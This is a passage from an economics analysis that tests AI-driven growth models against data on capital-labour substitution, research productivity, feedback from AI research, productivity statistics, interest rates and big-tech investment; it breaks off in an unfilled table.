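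This is the strongest evidence for a σ below 1, though it covers only manufacturing, and Andrew Young finds a higher σ in services.

Two surveys of the literature put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. As Alwyn Young reports, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the United States. The average for the whole economy was 0.54, and after correcting for the biases of particular methods they considered 0.45 to 0.87 plausible. Gechert and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Three-quarters were below 1, and correcting for journals publishing some results more readily than others gave about 0.5. Averaging thousands of estimates reduces random errors, but not the effect of an assumption that many of the studies share. Raval's factory estimates carry more weight because they don't need the usual assumption about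 trends.

### Estimates above 1

The best-known estimate above 1 comes from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who found that labour's share of income tended to fall further in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster. This suggests that firms readily replaced workers with cheaper capital. Nordhaus puts their figure at about 1.25, the value he uses in his simulation.

Grossman and Oberfield raise several objections to Karabarbounis and Neiman's estimate. It assumes that technical progress either augments only labour or helps both inputs equally, which excludes many of the proposed explanations for labour's falling share. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short used similar methods but allowed for changes in interest rates or selected the data differently, and estimated σ to be slightly below 1. Cheaper capital may also encourage people to get more education. If skilled workers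 and machines complement each other, this raises capital's share further and makes the estimate of σ too high.

Joachim Hubmer found a σ above 1 by comparing industries. Equipment has become cheaper relative to buildings, and industries that rely heavily on equipment saw larger increases in capital's share. His conclusion holds if equipment and buildings can be treated as one combined input, but it may not if equipment replaces unskilled workers while making skilled ones more useful. Oberfield and Raval also list an estimate of 1.3 to 1.6 by Thomas Piketty, though values above 1 are a minority.

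For information capital, Nordhaus compared changes in each asset's price with changes in its share of the value of all capital. An asset whose share rises as its price falls has an elasticity above 1. For 1929–2015, he estimated elasticities of 1.57 for information-processing equipment and 3.46 for intellectual property, which includes software. His estimates for 2000–15 are lower, at 0.60 for computers and 1.25 for software.

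These numbers only weakly support his model. The method gives an elasticity of 387 for research and development in the 1990s, presumably because its relative price barely moved. More importantly, the method measures how easily information capital replaces other capital rather than labour. When computers replaced typewriters and filing cabinets, it would have recorded easy substitution even if every computer still needed an operator. The main study he cites on computers and other inputs found an elasticity slightly above 1, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

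### Machines that seem to get worse

The low estimates imply that capital became less productive while machines were plainly improving. In the first table, a σ of 0.5 means that the productivity of capital fell by 0.9% a year for 34 years. Alwyn Young calculates that σ must be above 1.38 if neither capital nor labour became less productive between 1987 and 2021, and above 1.72 for 2004–21 alone.

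With σ at 0.5, hidden productivity growth could explain the discrepancy only if TFP had grown by 1.2% a year after 2004, instead of the measured 0.3%. Young considers an error of that size implausible.

Accepting a σ above 1.38 instead wouldn't bring the data much closer to Nordhaus's simulation. TFP growth is the average growth of capital's and labour's productivity, weighted by their shares of income. If labour's productivity didn't fall, capital's rose by at most 1.4% a year, which is TFP growth of 0.58% divided by capital's income share of 0.41. Capital per unit of labour grew by 1.7% a year, a figure that already counts better computers as more capital. Effective capital per worker therefore grew by at most 3.1% a year, whereas the hand calculation for Nordhaus's simulation gave 12.5%.

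Alwyn Young keeps a σ of about one half and explains the puzzle with task automation, which makes capital look less productive by spreading it over more tasks. A σ of 0.5 implies that capital's productivity falls at close to the 1.0% a year that Jones and Tonetti calculate with their task model. Young also tested the idea on 61 industries and found that, over the long run, capital's and labour's productivity moved in opposite directions, as they should if tasks pass from one to the other.

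But he finds a smaller role for automation in overall growth than Jones and Tonetti do. In the version of his model that fits best, these shifts account for between a sixth and a third of TFP growth. In the second-best version, they can account for all of it. His estimates also depend on an assumption, that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, but he finds that his main conclusions hold when he relaxes it.

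### Uzawa's theorem and steady growth

Hirofumi Uzawa's 1961 theorem links σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to the long record of steady growth. If output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates, technical progress must be labour-augmenting unless σ is exactly 1.

People build capital out of saved output, so on a steady path the quantity of capital grows as fast as output. If capital also kept improving, effective capital would grow faster than output. As in Nordhaus's model, capital's share of income, and with it the growth rate, would then stay constant only if σ were 1.

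Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, point out that US data seem to contradict this. Growth has been steady and most estimates of σ are below 1, yet investment goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods for at least half a century. Each dollar of saving therefore buys more capital than it used to, which has the same effect as capital becoming more productive.

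They prove that all three facts can hold together if production needs a third input, such as land or energy, and σ between capital and that input is 1. Improvements in capital can then make up for the slow growth of the third input. Suppose capital earns 30% of income and natural resources earn 8%, a share that Casey and Horii cite for the United States. If the quantity and quality of those resources are fixed and output grows by 3% a year, growth stays steady when

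0.30 × (improvement in capital) = 0.08 × 3%

or when capital improves by 0.8% a year. Faster improvement would upset the balance again.

The evidence that σ is 1 for these inputs is inconclusive. Some studies suggest a value of 1 for energy in the long run, and for land and buildings in particular industries. Casey and Horii's version of the model, fitted to American data, accounts for movements in labour's share between 1960 and 2000 but not for its fall since then.

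The extension means that falling equipment prices alone are not a sign that growth will accelerate. The theorem also doesn't prove that σ has been below 1, because it applies only to exactly steady paths, and an economy in the early stages of Nordhaus's model could look steady for decades if its machines improved slowly.

### Whether the estimates apply to AI

These estimates count most against Nordhaus's model as a description of the economy so far. The factory evidence puts σ well below the level his model requires, and the estimates above 1 depend on assumptions that are hard to defend.

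Task models fit the estimates much better. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 between tasks is compatible with an economy-wide estimate of 0.5. When wages rise, firms also give more tasks to machines, and most studies count this as substitution between capital and labour, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the measured one. The estimates don't test whether machines will eventually be able to do every task.

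In models with machine workers, the measured σ describes how easily ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, replaces labour, whether people or machines supply it. Prettner sets this elasticity at 1. The table repeats the earlier calculation for an economy the size of the United States, with σ at 0.5 and AI still a perfect substitute for people.

| Price of a machine worker | Long-run growth at σ = 1 | Long-run growth at σ = 0.5 |
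|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 16% | 10% |
| $15,000 | 35% | 14% |
| Close to zero | No limit | 22% |

These rates are before depreciation. Growth still rises far above its historical rate, but cheaper machine workers can no longer make it accelerate without limit, because the economy runs short of buildings and equipment for them to use. Further acceleration would need progress that also makes ordinary capital cheaper or more productive.

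Yango notes that there are few direct estimates of how easily AI replaces people. He uses estimates for ordinary capital as a guide and sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between AI and labour at 2, deliberately above most of them. In his model, AI starts to lower wages only when σ passes about 3.

The older estimates are a poor guide to that number because they mostly describe machines that needed people to run them. Grossman and Oberfield also warn that a single σ for all capital can't even predict the effects of robots getting cheaper relative to buildings. A better estimate would compare firms that face different wages for reasons unrelated to AI, as Raval did with factories. It would still describe only the AI systems those firms were using, and a new system that did a whole job without supervision could have a much higher σ.

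## How fast new ideas get harder to find

Growth might not accelerate even if machines replaced people perfectly, because research could get harder faster than the machines multiplied. Whether it accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ (the returns to extra research effort) to β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). For software that only improves itself, r has to exceed 1, but in an economy where machines do all the work, it only has to exceed the share of income that goes to fixed inputs.

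### Chips, corn and the whole economy

The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers working on it. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, so it covers laboratories and equipment as well as people.

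For the American economy as a whole, the technology is TFP. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the number of effective researchers rose 23-fold while TFP growth slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. If λ is 1, the research equation implies

fall in research productivity = β × growth of technology

TFP grew by about 1.65% a year, so β is 5.1/1.65, or about 3.1. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other cases.

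| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Computer chips | 7% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 6–10% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |
| Cancer and heart disease | about 5% | none | none |

Doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell faster for chips than in the whole economy, but density also doubled every two years, so each percentage point of progress made the next one only slightly harder. The range for corn depends on how much agricultural research counts as research on corn. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measure the years of life saved per clinical trial or publication. This measure shows falling productivity, but it can't be used to calculate β because it doesn't give a level of technology.

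The test for acceleration assumes that a 1% better technology supplies 1% more research effort. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of chip designers, so an r of 5 doesn't mean that chip research could accelerate itself.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this measure, but asks why it should be the benchmark. An alternative benchmark is whether a researcher still adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, which corresponds to a β of 1. By that standard, chip research has become easier, but research in the economy as a whole has still become harder. How "harder" is defined doesn't affect the tests for acceleration, which compare growth rates.

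A more serious problem is that TFP may depend on much besides research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found "remarkably weak" statistical evidence that research input affects TFP. If research caused only half of American TFP growth, β would be 6.2 and r would be 0.16.

### Putting the numbers into the two conditions

Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of 0.32. At that value, a feedback loop that works through ideas alone soon fades. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by 1%. The extra effort eventually improves technology by another 0.32%, which leads to a further 0.1%, and so on. The total improvement is less than 1.5%.

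The economy-wide loop passes its test if fixed inputs earn less than 32% of income. Land and natural resources earn roughly 10%, so an economy in which machines do all the work would pass easily. Today's economy fails because human labour is also a fixed input and earns about 60%. Labour's share would have to fall below 22% for the economy to pass, assuming land and natural resources still earned 10%. Even then, labour's share could rise again as machines multiply if human tasks are weak links.

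These results depend on λ being 1. With a lower λ, the same history also implies a lower β, because some of the apparent difficulty of finding ideas was really duplicated work. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year in the American data, and the growth rate of TFP shrank by about 0.8% a year (not percentage points). Any pair of values has to satisfy

−0.8 = λ × 4.3 − β × 1.65

The last column of the table assumes that machines do all the work and that land earns 10% of income.

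| λ | β that fits the same data | r | Rise in the growth rate when output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 5% |

The conclusions hold in every row because r stays well below 1 and well above 0.1. The speed of acceleration is less certain. With a λ of 0.25, output would have to double about 15 times for the growth rate to double once. Lowering λ to 0.5 while leaving β at 3.1 would give an r of 0.16, but that combination doesn't fit the data.

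### Estimates for software

Software research could differ from research in general, and the value of r that matters for AI systems improving themselves is the one for AI software. In computer chess, the field with the best data, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimate r at 0.825, slightly too low for acceleration. Their estimates across several kinds of software are nearer 1.25, and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of computing power and automation, uses that figure from their work.

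*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) estimates r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports the 90% ranges for these estimates as 0.73–2.09, 0.38–2.71 and 1.07–3.21. Only the last range lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

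Chan and colleagues discuss several biases in the estimates of r. Computing power grew rapidly over the period of the data, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Some methods also help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would instead make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the research workforce by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the result either way.

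The loop depends on how many AI researchers a stock of chips can run, and so on how much compute each one uses. But existing estimates mostly concern the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for training and running models.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says the evidence suggests that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but considers acceleration plausible enough to prepare for. The second interpretation seems fairer for now, because most of the ranges include values above and below 1.

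Agreement on r wouldn't settle how soon a singularity would arrive, because the timing also depends on the difference between λ and β. The earlier example of a singularity after 17 months used Chan and colleagues' λ and β, which are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates. They give an r of 1.39 and a difference of 0.39. GATE's defaults of about 0.4 and 0.32 give a similar r of 1.25, but a difference of only 0.08. With the same initial growth, the singularity would be nearly seven years away.

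### Whether computing power limits research

All these calculations treat research as work that AI systems can do alone, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

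How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power. If each accounts for half of research spending, unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips can multiply research effort by at most

2^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the infinite-software formula from the task models, applied to research.

| σ between researchers and computing power | Maximum increase in research effort |
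|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the second row. A thirtyfold increase would be dramatic, but the faster progress would eventually fade because effort would then stop rising while ideas kept getting harder to find. The post quotes Epoch AI's view that no good estimate of this elasticity exists.

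Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated all research computing alike, σ was about 2.6, which would mean researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, σ was close to zero, which would mean researchers could hardly make up for a shortage at all.

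Better algorithms can't remove the bottleneck under the second assumption. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let developers train more powerful models with the same chips, so researchers have to experiment on proportionally more powerful models. The number of useful experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run therefore stays the same. The assumption is too strong if small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. For some purposes, researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and Chan and colleagues think further research could improve the method.

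Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and so far neither input has become so scarce that adding more of the other was useless. This is some evidence against a tight limit. The evidence is weaker for experiments at the scale of the newest models, because these experiments have needed more computing power as the supply has grown.

Ho and Whitfill want companies to settle the matter with experiments. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what these could show in the next year or two. As long as AI can't do every part of the research, its returns will diminish as it uses up the improvements it can make, and those diminishing returns reveal little about a system that could do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both,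 which would be cheaper than running experiments.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the feedback from AI while people still do part of the research. They multiply

strength = r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency)

where each bracket is a percentage gain per 1% gain. If the product is above 1, AI progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips.

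One estimate puts r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs, at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one scale, a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

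The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop's strength is 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

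The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a broader METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research output also rises by less than engineers' speed on their own tasks, because research needs computing power too.

The value of r is just as uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all improvements together. The table shows how the result changes with the estimate used, with research inputs growing threefold a year in every case.

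| Algorithmic progress per year | r | Gain needed per ECI point | Strength if AI doubles productivity | Strength if AI quadruples it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes, so the conclusion that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration is reasonable but not secure. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would mean a lower r for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months.

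An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the loop would have just reached the threshold over those points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain from each point to be rising. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up research. At a strength of 0.56, with a constant supply of chips for training, steady growth in the other research inputs would eventually make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying process may start before anyone notices acceleration. In its model, companies that share improvements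 can cross the threshold together even if none would alone, so figures from a single company may understate the feedback.

### What the companies report

AI companies self-report other figures about their own research. Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. It also says the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the six months to August. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merges per day has risen about eightfold since 2024. OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays of AI agent running time for every human workday in mid-August.

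These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but they are weak evidence about r or the strength of the loop. Code is an input to research, and eight times as much of it won't necessarily bring eight times as many discoveries. Li and colleagues point out that OpenAI's counts don't estimate effective research labour, and that OpenAI itself mentions the growth in computing power as a confounding factor. Outsiders would need to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems to estimate the feedback properly, and almost none of this is public.

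Evidence on the quality of the work is mixed. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers in 64% of a set of research decisions, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. According to company documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

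Such unevenness could produce a burst of progress that then stops. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no computing power, efficiency only doubles. Some improvements also have limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

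An acceleration in AI research might not spread to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. They expect the narrow ones to accelerate first, in work whose results a machine can quickly check, such as coding and mathematics. In a survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

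## The models compared against the same data

Figures from a few AI companies can't show which growth model best describes the whole economy. The table compares the five accelerating models and the steady-growth model with the seven facts about past growth.

"Predicts" means the fact follows from the model's mechanism. "Built in" means the modeller assumed the fact or chose parameters to match it, so the match is not evidence for the mechanism. "Silent" means the model implies nothing either way, and a question mark means the verdict is doubtful.

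| Fact | Improving capital | People and ideas | Machine workers | Task automation | AI research | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady American growth | Fails? | Built in? | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Acceleration over 10,000 years | Silent | Predicts? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fails? |
| Rising capital share | Predicts? | Silent | Silent? | Built in | Silent | Fails? |
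| Flat capital-output ratio | Fails | Predicts | Predicts | Built in | Silent | Predicts |
| Cheap computing, small share of the economy | Fails? | Silent | Built in | Predicts? | Silent | Fails? |
| More research, no faster growth | Silent | Built in | Silent | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| σ (capital and labour) at or below 1 | Fails | Silent | Silent | Built in | Silent | Silent |

"People and ideas" is the version in which ideas get harder to find and richer families no longer have more children. "Steady growth" is the textbook model with Jones's research equation.

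Nordhaus's model of improving capital accounts for both clear failures, and its results on three other tests are doubtful. The model predicts that American growth should have been rising, but the rise could take more than a century to show if machines improved by less than 4% a year. It correctly predicts the direction of the capital share, but only if effective capital grows faster than output, which it hasn't. Information capital has become a larger part of the capital stock, as the model implies, but computers earn a smaller share of income than they did in the late 1990s.

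The people-and-ideas model's fit with steady American growth is doubtful, because population growth has fallen sharply since the 1820s but growth in income per person hasn't. The model also fits the 10,000-year record only partly, because growth was flat for most of the farming era.

The machine-worker model makes no prediction about the capital share unless Prettner's disputed estimate of automation's effect is correct. For the task-automation model, the doubtful result is its fit to the computing data. The model fits the fall in computers' share of income since the late 1990s, but it could also have fit a rise, because computers that take over new tasks push their share up.

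Steady growth conflicts with the 10,000-year record only if the model is meant to apply to all of history. It implies a constant capital share, but the share has risen modestly, mostly after 2000. Falling equipment prices should also disrupt steady growth when σ is below 1, though Casey and Horii showed that a third input can remove the conflict.

Counting successes in this table would be misleading. The flat capital-output ratio looks like a success for three models, but all three get it from the same piece of arithmetic. If people save a fraction s of output, capital wears out at rate δ and output grows steadily at rate g, the ratio settles at

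K/Y = s/(g + δ)

With a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and growth of 2%, the ratio of capital to output is 2.9. Any model with constant saving and steady growth gives this ratio, as long as machines don't keep improving.

The task automation model has no failures, but five of its six matches are built into it, and it has several adjustable parts, including automation rates that come from ChatGPT. Its main advantage is that the capital share can rise even when σ is below 1, which is impossible in Nordhaus's model. The machine workers and AI research models also have no failures, because both are the same as steady growth until machines can do the work.

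Some of the evidence could have contradicted a model but instead supported it. Kremer's isolated regions ranked by size, as his model predicted, and the straight line that Jones fitted to American incomes before 1930 came close to later incomes. These two results support different models, and neither shows what machines will be able to do.

### Nordhaus's tests, repeated every month

Nordhaus's data ended by 2015. A group that includes Erik Brynjolfsson and Philip Trammell now runs a similar exercise, the Transformation Tracker, and publishes it in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The tracker follows twelve American indicators that should eventually move if AI transforms the economy. These were the verdicts on 1 July 2026:

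| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry |

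The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. It reached the same conclusion in its *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), which used data up to May and counted two strong verdicts, three mild and seven neutral. The counts differ because of real interest rates. An earlier edition of the Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, published when the tracker was still called the "Takeoff Tracker", rated them neutral, with exactly the same comment that they were high but not decisively outside their historical range.

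The statistical test fits a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long the indicator tends to stray from it. The Lab then simulates thousands of possible paths after 2019, centred on the trend's value in 2010, as if the trend had stopped that year. The evidence is strong if the latest year's average is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, mild if it is between the 80th and 95th, and contradictory if it is at or below the 20th.

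Because change is measured from 2010, an indicator can count as strong evidence without any acceleration. Suppose a share of income has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997, with random swings of about 2 points around the trend. If that trend continues, the share will be 4.8 points above its 2010 level by 2026, and the cut-off for strong evidence is only about 3.3 points. The Lab chose 2010 because it wants to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. But the comments on both strong indicators describe a continuing historical upward trend, so neither verdict is a sign that AI has changed anything.

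Chance alone would also produce some positive results. If the twelve indicators had no trend and were independent, two or three would reach the 80th percentile at any given time, and six or more would do so only about 2% of the time. But they aren't independent. Four of the six positive indicators measure the growing weight of capital in the economy, or of computing and research within capital, and a data-centre boom moves several of them together. The Lab also values assets at current cost, so information equipment can gain share by becoming more expensive. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, reports that memory chips have recently become more expensive.

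The composition of capital has shifted, but growth in output and productivity has not. This fits Nordhaus's simulation, in which the composition of capital shifts before growth accelerates, but it would also fit an investment boom that never paid off.

### Why the tracker drops three of Nordhaus's tests

The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out σ because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain. It also leaves out productivity growth that the national accounts miss, because nobody publishes a regular series, but the Lab hopes to add this through its own project on measuring unpriced benefits.

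It leaves out the capital-output ratio because the ratio could rise or fall. Some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is extensive enough to increase output much, which would raise the ratio. Once machines do most of the work, each unit of capital may produce ever more output, which would lower it.

By the formula above, if growth rose from 2% to 30% a year with the same saving and depreciation, the ratio would eventually fall from 2.9 to about 0.6. Capital would be growing extremely fast, but people would only have had time to save up about seven months' worth of output.

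Even in Nordhaus's model, the ratio of capital to output can rise or fall, depending on how statisticians count machines. At the start of the run with σ at 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, output grows by 4.1% a year and the number of machines by 1.7%, so the ratio of machines to output falls by 2.4% a year. If better machines count as more capital, effective capital grows by 11.7% a year and its ratio to output rises by 7.6% a year. That rise ends when capital earns nearly all income, because output is then proportional to effective capital.

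So the Lab is right to leave the ratio out of a tracker meant to cover many kinds of transformation. But Nordhaus's model still doesn't fit the American figures, which are adjusted for quality and show no rise.

### Productivity growth in 2025 and 2026

American productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, and that labour's share of output is 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

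The quarterly figures vary too much to show whether growth is still rising. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the second quarter and 3.6% in the third, which implies an average of only about 1.4% over the two quarters before those. The Bureau first estimated second-quarter growth at 1.4%, then revised it up by 0.7 percentage points, which is as large as the difference in growth between the two business cycles.

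Economists disagree about what caused the productivity pickup. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and workers. A factory that puts idle machines to use gets more output per hour of work without new technology.

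The economist Imas had written that the productivity gains in studies of individual workers weren't yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he changed his mind and said in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (2026) that they were starting to appear.

Other sources mostly support the sceptics' view. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the economy-wide evidence early and mixed. According to Quartz, the report cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI has contributed just 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors, even though AI's effect on productivity isn't clear in aggregate data.

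The timing also supports the sceptics. The faster average starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't explain all of it. Some of AI's contribution to growth also comes from building data centres rather than using them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate by Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% GDP growth over the year to the end of 2025.

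Even if the pickup is credited to investment, AI may still have caused it. In the model of machine workers, AI raises output by adding to the capital stock, and TFP doesn't have to change. If capital earns 40% of income and purchases of machine workers raise the capital stock's growth by 5 percentage points, output grows 2 points faster, and growth accounting attributes the whole increase to capital. A test of TFP alone would miss this effect. It would show up in output growth, which the tracker rates as neutral.

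Even if AI caused the entire 0.7-point increase, several models would fit the data. Jones and Tonetti project an increase of about half a point by 2075 if past patterns of automation continue, and a steady-growth model allows for faster and slower decades.

### Interest rates

Two models that agree about the past can still differ in what they lead investors to expect. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, depend partly on such expectations. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab credits Chow and colleagues (2025) with formalising this argument. Without risk, the standard equation is

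r = ρ + g/ψ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. The remaining term, ψ (psi), measures how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. If ψ is 1 and people come to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, the interest rate rises by 8 percentage points. At a ψ of 0.5, it rises by 16.

Rates have not risen nearly that much. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds at 2.7% in 2026. If most investors confidently expected decades of explosive growth, it would be very hard to explain why they lend to the government at that rate.

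Uncertain growth has a much smaller effect on interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, growth comes in rare booms, with a 4% chance of one arriving each year. Cautious people save mainly for the years without a boom, so the chance of one does little to discourage saving. The table shows the model's results for an economy that AI already dominates, where booms add about 3.7 percentage points to expected consumption growth.

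| Risk aversion | Safe rate without AI | Safe rate with AI booms | Rise in the extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 3.9% | 5.9% | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.1 points |
| 6 (high) | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.6 points |

At a risk aversion of 3, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The yield on government bonds could rise by even less, because faster growth makes public debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this effect could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the increase in the United States.

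Interest rates can also rise for other reasons, such as heavier government borrowing or people saving less because they fear a catastrophe. The tracker's mild result on interest rates is therefore weak evidence that people expect acceleration. Low rates are good evidence only against a confident and widely shared expectation of it.

### What companies' investment implies

Wachter and Wachter's main evidence is company spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. If the companies are investing rationally, they must expect enough extra output to cover the cost.

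In the model, the AI sector's output is z^(1−α)·K^α, where z is productivity, K is capital and α is one third. The most profitable amount of capital is then proportional to z, so if companies want 2.7 times as much capital, they must believe that productivity is 2.7 times as high. The 2.7 increase in capital is calculated from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that the $155 billion invested in 2022 just replaced what wore out, so the companies started with $620 billion of capital. The companies expect to invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027. Of this, about $155 billion replaces the first year's wear, $1,047 billion expands the stock to 2.7 times its original size, and $1,250 billion replaces three years of wear on the larger stock.

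AI made up only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this increase adds about 5% to GDP. To get larger effects, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more booms of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output afterwards | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
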